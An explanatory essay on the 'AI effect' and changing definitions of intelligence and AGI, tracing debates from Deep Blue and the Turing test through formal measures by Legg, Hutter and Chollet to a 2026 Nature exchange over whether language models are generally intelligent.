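# Changing definitions of intelligence and their effect on AI forecasts

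## What the AI effect is, and what counts as a change of definition

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Chess is the usual example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no pure chess program would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996. Kasparov won that match, but Deep Blue took the opening game, and by then Hofstadter had changed his mind. "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he told the New York Times, in a story that also ran in The Spokesman-Review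 as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. Within days, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, by the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997), described "a lot of people rushing to assure us" that the machine was not intelligent.

### The saying and its versions

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described the pattern in the same year that Hofstadter made his guess. By her account, every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics said that this wasn't thinking. In the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, she described an "odd paradox" that results, in which other fields absorb the AI programs that work and AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. In a short piece for the website Edge, she explained the critics' reaction by calling the definition of thinking social rather than scientific,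 and she blamed a generation of Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence.

The best-known saying about the AI effect comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and its wording is disputed. Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." In his *CV*, Tesler dates the remark to about 1970 and gives it as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." He was mocking people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to call whatever a machine or an animal can do something else. His correction relies on his own memory, decades later. Garson O'Toole, who researches the origins of quotations, compiled a dated list of such sayings in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore* (2024). The earliest appearance of Tesler's preferred wording on that list is from 2017, in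 a quotation by Kasparov.

The two wordings differ more than they seem to, because "AI" in Hofstadter's version is the name of a research field, and the joke is that solved problems leave the field. O'Toole gives the example of early AI researchers who wrote programs to factor polynomials and do calculus. They made great progress, and the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms without anyone having to change their idea of intelligence.

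Most of the sayings on O'Toole's list are about the field of AI, while McCorduck's chorus and Tesler's own wording are about intelligence itself. Another researcher reported in 1971 that Bertram Raphael called AI a collective name for problems that people do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. "If it's useful, it isn't AI" dates from 1982, and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" from a few months later. In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly complained that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. A technology's loss of the label "AI" is therefore poor evidence that anyone has redefined intelligence, although people often cite it as such.

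Some definitions of the AI effect also take a side on whether the machine was intelligent. According to *AI Evaluation* (2014), a survey of how researchers test AI systems, tasks often stop counting as AI problems once machines solve them "without full-fledged intelligence." Anyone who accepts that wording has already accepted that the machine lacked intelligence and that dropping the task was correct. The survey traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who defined AI as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if humans did them. A person needs some intelligence to do long division, but it doesn't follow that a calculator does. Tesler and McCorduck attribute the same changes to prejudice. In MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* (2007), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described the choice: either people had learned that machines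 could think, or chess was "not such a deep game after all." The definition at the top of this section allows either answer.

### Definition, criterion and benchmark

Arguments about the AI effect go wrong when people confuse definitions, criteria and benchmarks. A definition states what intelligence is. A criterion is a task or score that someone says would show that a system is intelligent, or that it understands or reasons. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

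The AI researcher François Chollet's work includes a definition, a criterion and a benchmark. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he complained that AI researchers can't act on dictionary definitions of intelligence or measure anything with them. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up skill at tasks that are new to it. A criterion that fits this definition is that an intelligent system should be able to solve unfamiliar puzzles from a handful of examples, roughly as people do. His benchmark, ARC (later ARC-AGI), is a set of such puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the score is the share of puzzles solved.

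Suppose a system then scores very high. A critic could accept that it has met the criterion, or could say that the benchmark was a poor test of the criterion, perhaps because the system had practised on thousands of similar grids. A critic could also decide that solving unfamiliar puzzles is a poor sign of efficient learning. All of these responses keep Chollet's definition. A critic changes the definition only by now saying that intelligence is something other than efficient learning.

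In these terms, Hofstadter gave up a criterion, but it is less clear whether he gave up a definition. Davis thought the chess prediction was "thoroughly disproved" but still agreed with the idea behind it, which he took to be that a reasoner must be able to step outside a game and look at it from above. Deep Blue lacked this ability and could not have answered the question "What is checkmate?"

The definition of intelligence someone starts from also limits the objections they can consistently make later. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and others and concluded that most were compatible but stressed different aspects. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They treat reasoning, planning and abstract thought as capacities that help an agent do this, and they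 allow that other capacities, some of which humans may lack, could help too. Someone who holds this view can object that Deep Blue pursued only one goal in one environment, but not that it merely searched through moves.

### Four kinds of change

Raising a criterion means requiring more than before. For example, after the 1996 match, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo asked in a story carried by The Spokesman-Review what the "new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go, which no machine had yet mastered.

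Lowering a criterion means requiring less. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Someone who reserves the term for machines that can do most paid work, and later applies it to a chatbot because it beats an educated adult on many written tests, has lowered the criterion for AGI.

Replacing a criterion means switching to a different kind of test. The logician Selmer Bringsjord did this with chess in The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*. He argued that chess reduces in theory to a series of mathematical operations, and that the true test is the ability to create, for example to write fiction.

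The fourth kind of change makes a vague criterion precise. Alan Turing did this in 1950 when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges text with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for deliberately replacing a defective everyday concept with an exact one that suits some purpose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies the idea to AGI.

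In practice it is hard to tell the fourth kind from raising or lowering the bar. For example, Aguilera Briones points out that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The bar is low if the phrase means typical adults answering exam questions, and high if it means specialists working on month-long projects. Either reading can pass for clarification, and the best check is whether the person who used the vague phrase would have accepted the exact version *before* seeing the result. Even Turing's case is unclear, since Chollet argues that Turing meant the game largely as a device in a philosophical argument. If so, the many people who treated it as the field's official test were holding Turing to a criterion he never quite set.

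### Who moved the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts is a form of inconsistency, so the accusation has to be made against a particular person. It is strongest against someone who stated a criterion, watched a machine meet it, and then asked for something else. Hofstadter comes close. He published his view of chess, and by 1996 he had moved the line to music and literature, which he said required a soul. In his favour, he announced the change himself and argued that a machine can bypass deep thinking in chess the way an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings.

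The charge is weak when one person set the old criterion and another set the new one. In that same 1996 story Herbert Simon, an economics Nobel laureate who had worked on chess programs since the 1950s, called what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle, who had already written a book arguing against the possibility of mechanical thought, likened it to a pocket calculator. Neither man demanded chess and then dismissed it, though combining Simon's standard with Searle's verdict makes it look as if a single critic did.

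People can also mistake a failed forecast for a change of definition, as they might with McDermott. In 1996 he told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best chess players, and he was wrong within a year or so. He then called Deep Blue unintelligent because it was so narrow. Nothing in his article suggests that he had ever thought winning at chess was enough for intelligence, so his reply is not evidence of a changed criterion, even if it looks like a sore loser's.

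Most versions of the accusation name no individual. "Each time AI surpasses the bar for achieving human skills, we raise it," Deni Ellis Béchard wrote in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. But a public can seem to raise its bar even when none of its members have, because people whose criterion a machine has met stop arguing, and the critics still talking are those who always wanted more. Showing that a community changed its definition requires questioning the same people, or at least comparable groups, at two dates.

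### What people have meant by AGI

The term AGI has two origins. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, where he warned that such AI, along with molecular manufacturing, had implications far beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had not heard of Gubrud's paper when he was choosing a book title in the early 2000s. He thought his working title, "Real AI," was too controversial, so he emailed friends for ideas, and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he didn't love it but preferred it to the alternatives. Béchard's article presents AGI as a term people adopted after machines kept meeting narrower standards. Goertzel's working title does suggest that sort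 of dissatisfaction, but Gubrud used the term in a discussion of war.

The definitions in circulation now set quite different bars:

- OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as Scientific American quotes it.
- "Levels of AGI," a 2023 proposal by researchers at Google DeepMind: a ladder that grades how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it handles. The rung closest to most earlier uses of the term is "Competent AGI," at which a system matches at least a typical skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks.
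- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a term from surveys of AI researchers: unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL), from the same surveys: machines could fully automate every occupation.

When people use Chollet's definition for AGI, the criterion is learning speed, not work or wages. Another proposal, by 33 authors, is to test whether a system matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult, using a theory from the psychology of human mental testing.

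Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones applied these approaches to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met a definition based purely on task performance, but not the DeepMind ladder, the psychological battery or Chollet's learning test. The economic definition couldn't be applied without data on whether machines were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and the systems have improved a great deal since, so the individual results don't deserve much weight. The disagreement between the definitions is more robust, because it follows largely from their wording.

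Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the resulting confusion an "illusion of consensus", in which people share a word and assume they share a goal. They object to hiding disagreement over a concept, but don't think the disagreement is bad in itself. They compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which people also contest for good reasons.

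Hidden disagreement about definitions makes forecasts hard to interpret. A forecast gives a date for reaching a target, so the date can change because the world changed or because the target did, and the date alone doesn't show which. In a survey that Aguilera Briones cites, AI researchers gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116, 69 years later, though a casual reader might take the two phrases for synonyms. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade is easier to assess. It was wrong by about thirty years, and the error is easy to measure because beating the world champion at chess meant the same thing in 1997 as in 1957.

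## When dropping a test of intelligence is justified: the arguments

The feat that Simon predicted in 1957 stayed the same for forty years, but people changed their minds about what it would show. This was reasonable, because passing a test is evidence of intelligence, and evidence becomes weaker once people learn that something else could easily have produced it.

### How much a pass should count

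Suppose someone gives a machine a 1% chance of having general intelligence before it takes a test. They think a machine with general intelligence would pass 90% of the time, and a narrow machine, which can do little besides the task, only 1% of the time. If 10,000 such machines took the test, 100 would have general intelligence, and 90 of those would pass. Of the other 9,900, 99 would pass. So 90 of the 189 passes would come from generally intelligent machines, and a pass raises the probability from 1% to about 48%.

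Then engineers discover that fast search is enough to win, so narrow machines also pass 90% of the time. Now 8,910 narrow machines pass alongside the 90 intelligent ones, and a pass leaves the probability that a machine is intelligent at 1%. The person still means the same thing by intelligence and expects the same of an intelligent machine, but has learned something about narrow machines. Even if narrow machines passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability to only about 8%.

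This reasoning also applies to failures. If intelligent and unintelligent machines both pass a test 90% of the time, both fail it 10% of the time, so a failure isn't evidence either. Someone who drops chess as a test because search can win it also has to stop citing machines' losses at chess as a sign that they can't think.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet gives much the same answer to McCorduck's complaint about the chorus of critics. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been applied to many other skills. A program can come to play well without using such an ability. Chollet thinks that people who complain of an AI effect confuse the engineers' intelligence with the program it produced.

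The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended stricter standards for machines in a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but one who knows that people have been making convincing fakes should look harder. Maudlin argued that knowing how a machine came about is relevant in the same way, and that taking it into account isn't bias.

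This argument is weakest in its estimate of how often a narrow machine would pass, because a critic can raise that estimate at will. Deep Blue's success was easy to explain, since IBM had built it to search chess positions. But a critic who insists that some trick must explain a success, without being able to describe the trick, has raised the estimate without learning anything. Passes on different tests also strengthen the evidence, as long as one trick doesn't explain them all. At the original rates, two independent passes would raise the probability from 1% to about 99%.

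### Arguments that behaviour is never enough

Some philosophers hold that no number of passes could settle whether a machine is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that takes the Turing test for an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences can be typed in that time, and Block supposed that a large and clever team had recorded every string that reads as a conversation in which one party replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Its replies are always sensible, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belonged to the programmers.

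He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about, because at least one way of producing the right answers rules intelligence out. In his view, Martians who acted as we do but processed information differently would still be intelligent.

Block anticipated the objection that he was giving the word "intelligent" a new meaning. He replied with the example of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned this would stop citing the games as proof of Jones's genius, without needing a new definition of intelligence. Block also borrowed an argument about words for natural kinds from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Something can meet all the usual criteria for a kind and turn out not to belong to it. Iron pyrites looks like gold, for example, and people who say it isn't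 gold haven't changed the meaning of "gold".

The obvious objection to Block's lookup machine is its size. His rough estimate was 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his target was a claim about the concept of intelligence. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), a blog post by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, summarises a calculation of how much information physics allows a machine to store and retrieve. By that calculation, a machine that only memorises could keep up a Turing test for a few seconds at most. Both can be right, because passing the test can be evidence of intelligence even if it doesn't define it. If Shieber's calculation holds, a machine that converses well for an hour isn't doing it by pure lookup.

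Another reply adds a condition to the definition, so that a system counts as intelligent only if it answers sensibly without its search growing exponentially. Block pointed out that this concedes his argument, because the new condition is about the system's internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply in a philosophy journal, disputes Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence.

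Maudlin used the lookup table argument against language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots. He said these models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe. That follows only if language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Searle, who likened Deep Blue to a pocket calculator, published the other famous argument in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules, and passes back answers that a native speaker would find good, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough by itself for understanding.

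The most common reply, known as the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rulebook and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the systems reply say that his head would then contain a second system, whose understanding the man needn't share. Others propose connecting the system to cameras and limbs so that its symbols have something to refer to. Searle replied that this only supplies more symbols.

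The two arguments have different consequences for tests. Block allows that a machine with the right kind of processing would be intelligent, so evidence about how it works could change his verdict. Searle holds that running a program is never enough for intelligence, however well the program performs. He never offered a criterion based on performance, so his dismissal of Deep Blue was consistent. But the Chinese room answers every question correctly, so his argument gives no reason to expect computers to fail at any task.

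### Two definitions that name no task

A definition that mentions no particular task can't become obsolete when a machine masters one. Legg and Hutter noticed the problem in *Universal Intelligence*. Memory and arithmetic were once hallmarks of intelligence and are now trivial for a machine, and they expected the concept to keep evolving as technology advanced. Their own definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, was meant to escape this, and they turned it into a formula:

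$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent, π, can be anything that chooses an action based on the history so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in an environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each V is weighted by 2^−K, which halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The sum of these weighted rewards is Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

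Deep Blue earns nearly all the reward available in chess, but its total score is very low because chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue does badly in all the others. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. Someone who held this definition in 1997 would have had no reason to revise it when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

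The drawback is that nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter call the formula a definition, not a test, and compare it to the mathematical definition of randomness. Statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of pattern, but they don't define a random sequence as one that passes their checks, since someone could then construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. By the same reasoning, a beaten test should be replaced with a better test of the same thing. Legg later tried to build one with Veness, and in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) they admitted that getting from the formula to a practical test isn't straightforward.

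The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure K. Changing the language alters each length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of twenty bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million.

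Chollet's formula concerns learning. Leaving out some subscripts, it is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

T is a task, and the average is taken over the tasks the evaluator has chosen. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that course. GD, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution that remains to be found given the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the system starts with, and E, for experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training. Other things being equal, a system that needs twice as much information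 to reach the same skill scores half as high.

On Chollet's view, a designer can raise a system's skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice, without making the system more intelligent. So no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn new tasks across a broad range. Chollet doesn't present this as the one true definition of intelligence, and the result depends on the scope and values the evaluator chooses.

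A system trained on most of the internet could in principle score high on Legg and Hutter's measure and low on Chollet's. Legg and Hutter's measure has no penalty for training, so an agent gets full credit for what it can do, even if it starts out knowing a great deal. Much of the dispute over language models is about this difference between the two measures.

### The exchange in Nature

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February 2026, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks drew on philosophy, machine learning and linguistics to argue that current language models have general intelligence. They defined this informally as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", as quoted by Daily Nous. They conceded that any exact threshold is arbitrary but argued that none is needed for clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence,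 and pocket calculators, which don't.

Their main principle is to ask no more of a machine than of a person. According to the university's account, by Erika Johnson, they think general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like way of working, or abilities beyond a human's. They propose increasingly demanding levels of evidence instead of a single decisive test. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, where GPT-4.5 had already been judged human more often than actual humans were. The next is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, which they judge the best models have reached. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

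They answer the usual objections similarly. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. The models have no bodies, but we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. They act only when prompted, but so did the Oracle of Delphi. They need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Anyone who claims that the models merely recombine their training data should be able to say what this prevents them from doing. If the claim is revised after every success to predict failure at something slightly harder, it is, in their view, dogma and not science.

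Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered in a short piece in Nature and a longer one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on Gary Marcus's newsletter. They returned the accusation, saying that the claimants had moved the standard by weakening the original meaning of AGI. By their account, the term meant flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, for many years before people replaced that meaning with benchmark scores or shares of economic work. Commercial incentives grew over the same period. *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026) quotes a summary in which Capraro lists the shifted definition first.

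They also argue that different processes can produce the same outputs. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them can do it with photographs they have never seen, yet few would credit them with abstract thought. In one of the critics' own studies, language models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable. But when there was little evidence, people hedged or withheld judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts.

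The older definitions support each side less than it thinks. The critics cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning of general intelligence, but that definition puts "no limits on the internal workings of the agent". It is almost entirely behavioural, so it can't support the complaint that behaviour is insufficient evidence. It also doesn't require an agent to set its own goals, because the reward supplies the goal from outside. The critics say the term was not about batteries of tests, but they also cite the 2025 proposal by 33 authors, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as splitting general intelligence into ten domains and testing each with adapted psychometric batteries.

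Their history is also doubtful. Aguilera Briones notes that a survey two decades ago had already collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, which makes it hard to speak of one original standard. But the critics' emphasis on coping with novelty does go back to definitions written before any modern chatbot, so they didn't invent it to keep today's chatbots from passing.

Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it anthropocentric bias to require tasks that involve a body, as the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out in the Daily Nous thread. A radio alien might be intelligent without meeting their definition. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as interchangeable. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't give them a threshold either, and it covers every computable environment, of which human exams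 sample very few. The comparison of slow and fast chess masters simply denies Chollet's definition, since he holds that intelligence is the speed of learning.

In a letter published in *Intelligenza umana e LLM* and in Nature that April, Vannacci objected to judging people and machines the same way. We infer human intelligence from behaviour because the mind is a black box, Vannacci argued, but engineers built language models and know their operating principles. This is Maudlin's point again, but it is weaker for language models than it was for Deep Blue, because knowing that a model learned by predicting text doesn't reveal what it learned in order to predict well. As Bergen said in Johnson's article, "we do not understand why we were successful."

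Several of the critics' factual premises describe what models could do when the critics wrote, so later results can overturn them. They played down AI proofs of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the models were recombining known techniques and some of the problems were merely obscure. The obscurity objection doesn't apply once a model proves something that many mathematicians have tried and failed to prove. The critics also said that models struggle with long-horizon reasoning, which stops being true once models reliably finish long projects.

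The critics' other premises are harder to dispute but support their case less. Chen and colleagues grant that models don't form their own goals, but deny that intelligence requires it. The critics also cited an estimate that AI would add no more than 0.66% to productivity over ten years. But slow gains can come from slow adoption, and it is odd to rely on economic evidence while complaining that others define AGI economically.

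### Whether minds fit on one line

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that there is a human level that a machine is either above or below, though both sides of the Nature exchange talk as if there were. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many kinds of goal and environment, and no neutral way to weight them. One model can give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives it a very different number. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and argues that humans aren't truly general, so definitions of AGI modelled on them are inconsistent.

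Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and bad at others that people find easy. A classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle makes an error no human would, but that alone doesn't show that it lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions doesn't show that we lack it. By the same argument, a machine's high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has broad ability. Such scores may correlate with other abilities in humans, but we have no reason to assume that they do in a different kind of system.

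Some comparisons are still possible. The two philosophers accept that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. The weight given to each dimension hardly matters when one system does better on nearly all of them, but it matters a great deal when each system is far ahead on different ones. In that case, "has it reached human level?" can have several defensible answers.

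Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has made the related observation that a vague forecasting target seems precise when it is far off and becomes less clear as it gets closer. Suppose two definitions of AGI would be met in 2030 and 2045. In 1990, both were "decades off", and people had little reason to choose between them. In 2028, one is two years away and the other seventeen. People who start arguing over the wording at that point may be acting in good faith, because the wording has only just begun to matter, but that is also when they have the most to gain from choosing a convenient reading.

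### Checking a revision

Dropping a test is more likely to be an honest revision than a convenient one if someone gave the reason before an AI system passed the old test, and if the new test also applies to humans and predicts a failure that people could observe.

The worry about memorised answers was raised decades before a chatbot could hold a conversation, which counts in its favour. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, mentioned the lookup table in 1956, and Block analysed it in 1981. An objection raised after a machine passes can still have value, but it should rest on something people have since learned about how the machine passed, not just on disappointment with the result.

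A test that most people would fail is a poor criterion for the kind of intelligence most people have. A test that required revolutionary discoveries, or freedom from systematic error, would exclude nearly everyone. The same test can still carry different weight for a person and a machine, as the examples of Maudlin's fruit and Chollet's chess player show. But a critic can't consistently require a machine to have an ability that people manage well without.

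The requirement to name an observable failure rules out the most arguments. The objection that a model "only approximates intelligence statistically" is compatible with any performance unless its supporters say what the approximation will get wrong. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus name failures that others can test for: they say models struggle with long tasks and do worse in unfamiliar conditions. If they still reject the claim of general intelligence once models can do the long tasks, they should make a new prediction before the next result comes in.

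## The written record from chess to the Turing test

That check needs dated statements by named people from both before and after the machine succeeded. There are a fair number of these for chess, Go and the Turing test, but many of the best-known quotations cover only one of the two periods.

### Chess

The computer scientists who took up chess wanted a hard problem on which to study how intelligent a computer could be. They had no theory that the game measured intelligence, and "somehow, they backed into chess," as the computer scientist Monty Newborn put it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013). Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon made a stronger claim for the game in 1958, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Their own program tried to imitate grandmasters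 and, according to Dr. Dobb's, needed more than an hour for each move.

In a speech the year before, Simon and Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition," prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. In the same speech they said the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create," so Simon never treated chess as a test a machine had to pass before he would call it a thinker. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts from the speech.

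In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly observed that no program could yet play even amateur chess. People often misremember this as a forecast. Two years later a program written at MIT beat him, to the delight of AI researchers. Dreyfus replied that he had described the programs of 1965 and had not set limits on later ones. He also made a riskier, wider argument that strong players zero in on the promising part of a position without counting through the alternatives, and that the number of possibilities would overwhelm a program that had to count through them.

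At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he replied "No way," according to Scientific American (1990). Ten months later a program called Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

Deep Blue won by examining positions very fast. It considered each legal move, every reply, its own answers to those replies, and so on for six or more steps. An evaluation function scored each resulting position, and the machine played the move that led to the best one. The Dish's *An Architect of A.I* (2013) puts its top speed at 330 million positions a second, while Kasparov could weigh only a few dozen before he had to decide. A chess position offers roughly 35 legal moves, so looking six steps ahead means about 1.8 billion lines, which would take about nine seconds at 200 million positions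 a second. Each further step multiplies the total by 35. Chess programs keep the work manageable by skipping branches that can't affect the choice. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits Simon and Newell with inventing this method, called alpha-beta, which several others, including John McCarthy, found independently.

In May 1997 Kasparov lost the rematch 3.5 to 2.5. Chabris pointed out in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov's title wasn't at stake, so a strict reader could say that the 1957 forecast never came true.

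In a 1996 story in The Spokesman-Review, Simon said he had expected selectivity to bring computers level with people and hadn't understood that brute force would do it. He still called Deep Blue a thinker, because its software recognised and discarded useless possibilities, as people do, though in a different ratio to raw calculation. This fits poorly with the 1958 claim that a successful chess machine would reveal the core of human intellect, since a machine that succeeds mostly by calculating reveals much less of it. Simon kept calling the machine a thinker partly by setting a lower standard for thinking.

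Hofstadter's case is more mixed than his famous remark suggests. His guess about chess was on a list of questions and speculations near the end of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which also covered music. He thought programs would one day write beautiful music, but only after they had emotions as complex as ours. When he told the reporter in 1996 that music and writing require a soul, he was returning to a criterion he had published seventeen years earlier. He dropped chess from the list after a machine mastered it but kept the rest.

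Hofstadter also had a standing complaint about computer chess that didn't depend on who won. "Does that tell you something about how we play chess? No," he said of Deep Blue in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. But he didn't keep finding reasons to dismiss machines. In 2023 he told Amy Jo Kim, in the *Doug Hofstadter* episode of her podcast, that recent AI systems had brought down some of his core beliefs and that he found the experience traumatic.

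Kasparov changed his mind about whether Deep Blue was intelligent. In the first game of their 1996 match, it gave up a pawn for no return that he could calculate. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he called this his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence." He then learned that the machine had calculated that it would win the pawn back six moves later, and he asked whether a move made for reasons so different from his own was an intelligent one. Years later, in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that the superiority of computers at chess had "always been just a matter of time" and that Deep Blue was about as intelligent as a programmable alarm clock. He had an obvious motive for belittling the machine that beat him, but he also had a good reason to revise his view, because he had learned how it chose the move that impressed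 him.

Writing between the two matches, Davis argued that Kasparov had won the first by abstracting from the play to find the program's weaknesses and exploit them. He said that even if a later program won, a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who cannot. Kasparov's loss in 1997 therefore did not require Davis to retract his conclusion, but it did remove his evidence, since he had said that Kasparov's earlier victory proved Hofstadter "profoundly right."

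McDermott called Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent. He thought it was too narrow to be very intelligent, but he disagreed with critics who dismissed its search as blind. He argued that any real explanation of intelligence will explain it by small steps that are not themselves intelligent, and that the firing of neurons would look just as blind. Like Hofstadter, he compared Deep Blue to an aircraft, but he drew the opposite conclusion. He said that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess was like denying that a plane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

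McCarthy objected to how people had done computer chess research. The Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the fruit fly of AI, meaning that it was convenient for experiments. In a 1997 review of Newborn's book about the match, McCarthy compared the field to geneticists who had spent the century breeding flies to race, which would have taught them a little biology and produced some very fast flies. He also noted, in a passage that Chess Programming Wiki quotes, that chess programs rely on "the limited effective branching of the chess move tree," a convenient feature of chess.

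### Go

In Go, a player typically has around 250 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means searching about 240 trillion lines. A machine with Deep Blue's speed would need two weeks to do that, but only seconds to search to the same depth in chess. Writing a function that could tell who was winning was also much harder for Go than for chess.

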